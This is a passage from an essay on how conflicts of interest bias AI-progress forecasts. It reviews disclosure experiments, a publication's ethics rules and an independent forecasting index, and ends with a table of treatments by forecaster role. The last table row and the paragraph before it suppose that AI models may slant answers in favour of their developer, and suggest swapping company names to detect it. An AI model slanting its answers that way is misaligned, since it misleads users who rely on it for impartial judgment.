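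Discounting fails completely if the forecaster would report the same number whatever they believed. Under the shading formula, an executive with enough influence and little fear of being wrong would do this. That executive's forecast deserves no weight, though the company's test results may still be valuable. A forecaster who expects a discount can also exaggerate to make up for it. If readers halve every claimed increase, someone who wants them to add ten points can claim twenty.

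### Telling people about the stake

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects an audience from this kind of exaggeration. Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers got a closer look and suggested a value. The researchers paid some advisers for the accuracy of the guesses. They paid others more when the guesses were too high, and told the guessers about this in half of those cases.

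Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added. With disclosure, the advisers earned more and the guessers did worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers exaggerated partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

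The experiment may exaggerate the problem for forecasters with reputations to protect, because the advice was anonymous and a jar of coins has a definite value. It may also understate the problem, because a guesser who had seen the jar was better placed to doubt an adviser than most readers are to doubt an AI company. The guessers also had no estimate from someone without the same conflict of interest, whereas readers can often get one.

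Disclosure can still help by discouraging people from taking on conflicts of interest before they give advice. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict tended to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, AI forecasters often have this choice, and one might sell shares to avoid having to mention them in every article. Publishing interests also lets journalists check them and lets an organisation decide who should write or judge a question.

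The AI publication Transformer combines the approaches in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. It forbids staff to own or bet on shares in companies it covers, or to own AI funds, but lets them own broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company but can write about its competitors if the article discloses the connection. Transformer also names its main funder, Coefficient Giving, in the document and states its view that transformative AI may arrive in the coming decades.

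The rule on competitors seems too lenient. A damaging story about OpenAI could help a reporter whose spouse owns Anthropic shares, so disclosure leaves much of the conflict in place. The ban on shares is easier to defend, and forecasting organisations could easily copy it. A forecaster who sells shares keeps all of their expertise, just as witnesses who signed away an interest could still say what they had seen. If a lock-up stops a company's staff from selling, the forecasting organisation could keep them off questions about that company until they can sell.

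A useful disclosure would include roughly how much money is involved, who could withdraw it and, if known, which answer it favours. From "The author holds $2 million in Anthropic shares, which gain if investors expect faster progress", readers can learn the size of the stake and the direction in which it could bias the author, whereas "The author has links to the AI industry" mostly makes them suspicious without indicating a direction.

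### An estimate without the developers

In 2026 a small company proposed to avoid the problem by producing an estimate with experts whom AI developers don't pay. It would combine the experts' judgments with public measurements of AI systems to score how close AI is to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company's founder argues that the people with the most money at stake are the worst placed to say when AGI will arrive, and that no widely used estimate comes from people without a financial stake.

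Removing developers' money would deal with one bias, as the founder accepts, but not with the others. Most of the qualified experts would work in AI capabilities, governance or forecasting, so their grants, reputations or consulting work would depend on interest in AI. The company plans to report the spread of their answers but keep individual scores private. Readers therefore couldn't check whether experts with similar funding gave similar answers.

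The estimate also can't be scored against events, because the company hasn't defined superintelligence precisely. The founder criticises developers for announcing dates without clear definitions or any penalty for being wrong, but an expert who says 0.4 faces no greater penalty. The company sells an analysis of the index. The founder discloses this and says it gives the company a reason to be accurate, but the argument is less convincing because subscribers can't check whether the index is accurate.

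Even a well-designed version would lose inside knowledge. In the earlier example, ten outsiders had a variance of 112.5, or a typical error of 10.6 points. Combining them with ten insiders who share a 12-point bias reduces the typical error to 8 points. An estimate from people without developer money is therefore more useful alongside an insiders' estimate than in place of it. If the two groups answer the same precise question, readers can see the gap and decide how much weight to give each estimate. They would still have to work out how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from money.

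### Treatment in each role

The treatments in the table assume that an ordinary reader or a government adviser is using the forecast. They should be stricter if a law takes effect when a forecast crosses a threshold, especially if honest estimates are close to that threshold.

Executives' views should be discounted more heavily than their employees' because executives have much more influence. Evaluators have a weaker stake in any particular answer, and banning them from judging would often leave nobody competent to do it. They should still step aside when the ruling concerns a company that pays them, or when they would be judging their own forecast.

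It is useful to consult campaigners on opposite sides because they can check each other's wording. A user can repeat the test of changing the company's name to see whether an AI model's answers change. Comparing models from rival developers provides another check, although they may have learned the same errors from the same public text.

| Forecaster | Likely direction | Influence | Private knowledge | Writing the question | Supplying evidence | Forecasting | Judging the outcome |
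|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer executives | Faster progress; unclear on risk | Very high | Very high | Comment only | Accept, but ask for the full record | Discount heavily | Exclude |
| Employees with equity | Faster progress; unclear on risk | Usually low alone | High | Comment only | Accept and check | Discount; count colleagues as one source | Exclude |
| Investors | Faster, profitable progress | High for well-known funds | Some | Comment only | Accept; purchases say more than interviews | Discount; disclose holdings | Exclude |
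| Chip firms | Faster progress; lower risk | High | Some, mainly about orders | Comment only | Accept sales data | Correct for direction, then discount | Exclude |
| Grant-funded researchers | Higher but reducible risk, if funders are worried | Moderate | Usually low | Allow, with review by sceptics | Accept; name funders | Small discount; disclose | Allow unless funding depends on the answer |
| Evaluators | Higher risk in general; perhaps gentler on hosts | Moderate to high | High if embedded | Allow, with outside review | Accept; mark redactions | Small discount; disclose | Allow, except for paying clients and their own forecasts |
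| Campaigners | Higher risk for a pause; lower for acceleration | High when lobbying | Usually low | Comment only; consult both sides | Accept if others can check it | Correct for direction, then discount | Exclude |
| AI models | Varies; may favour the developer | High if many people rely on them | Usually little | Draft only; a person decides | Check sources and look for omissions | Swap company names and compare rival models | Exclude on questions about their developer |
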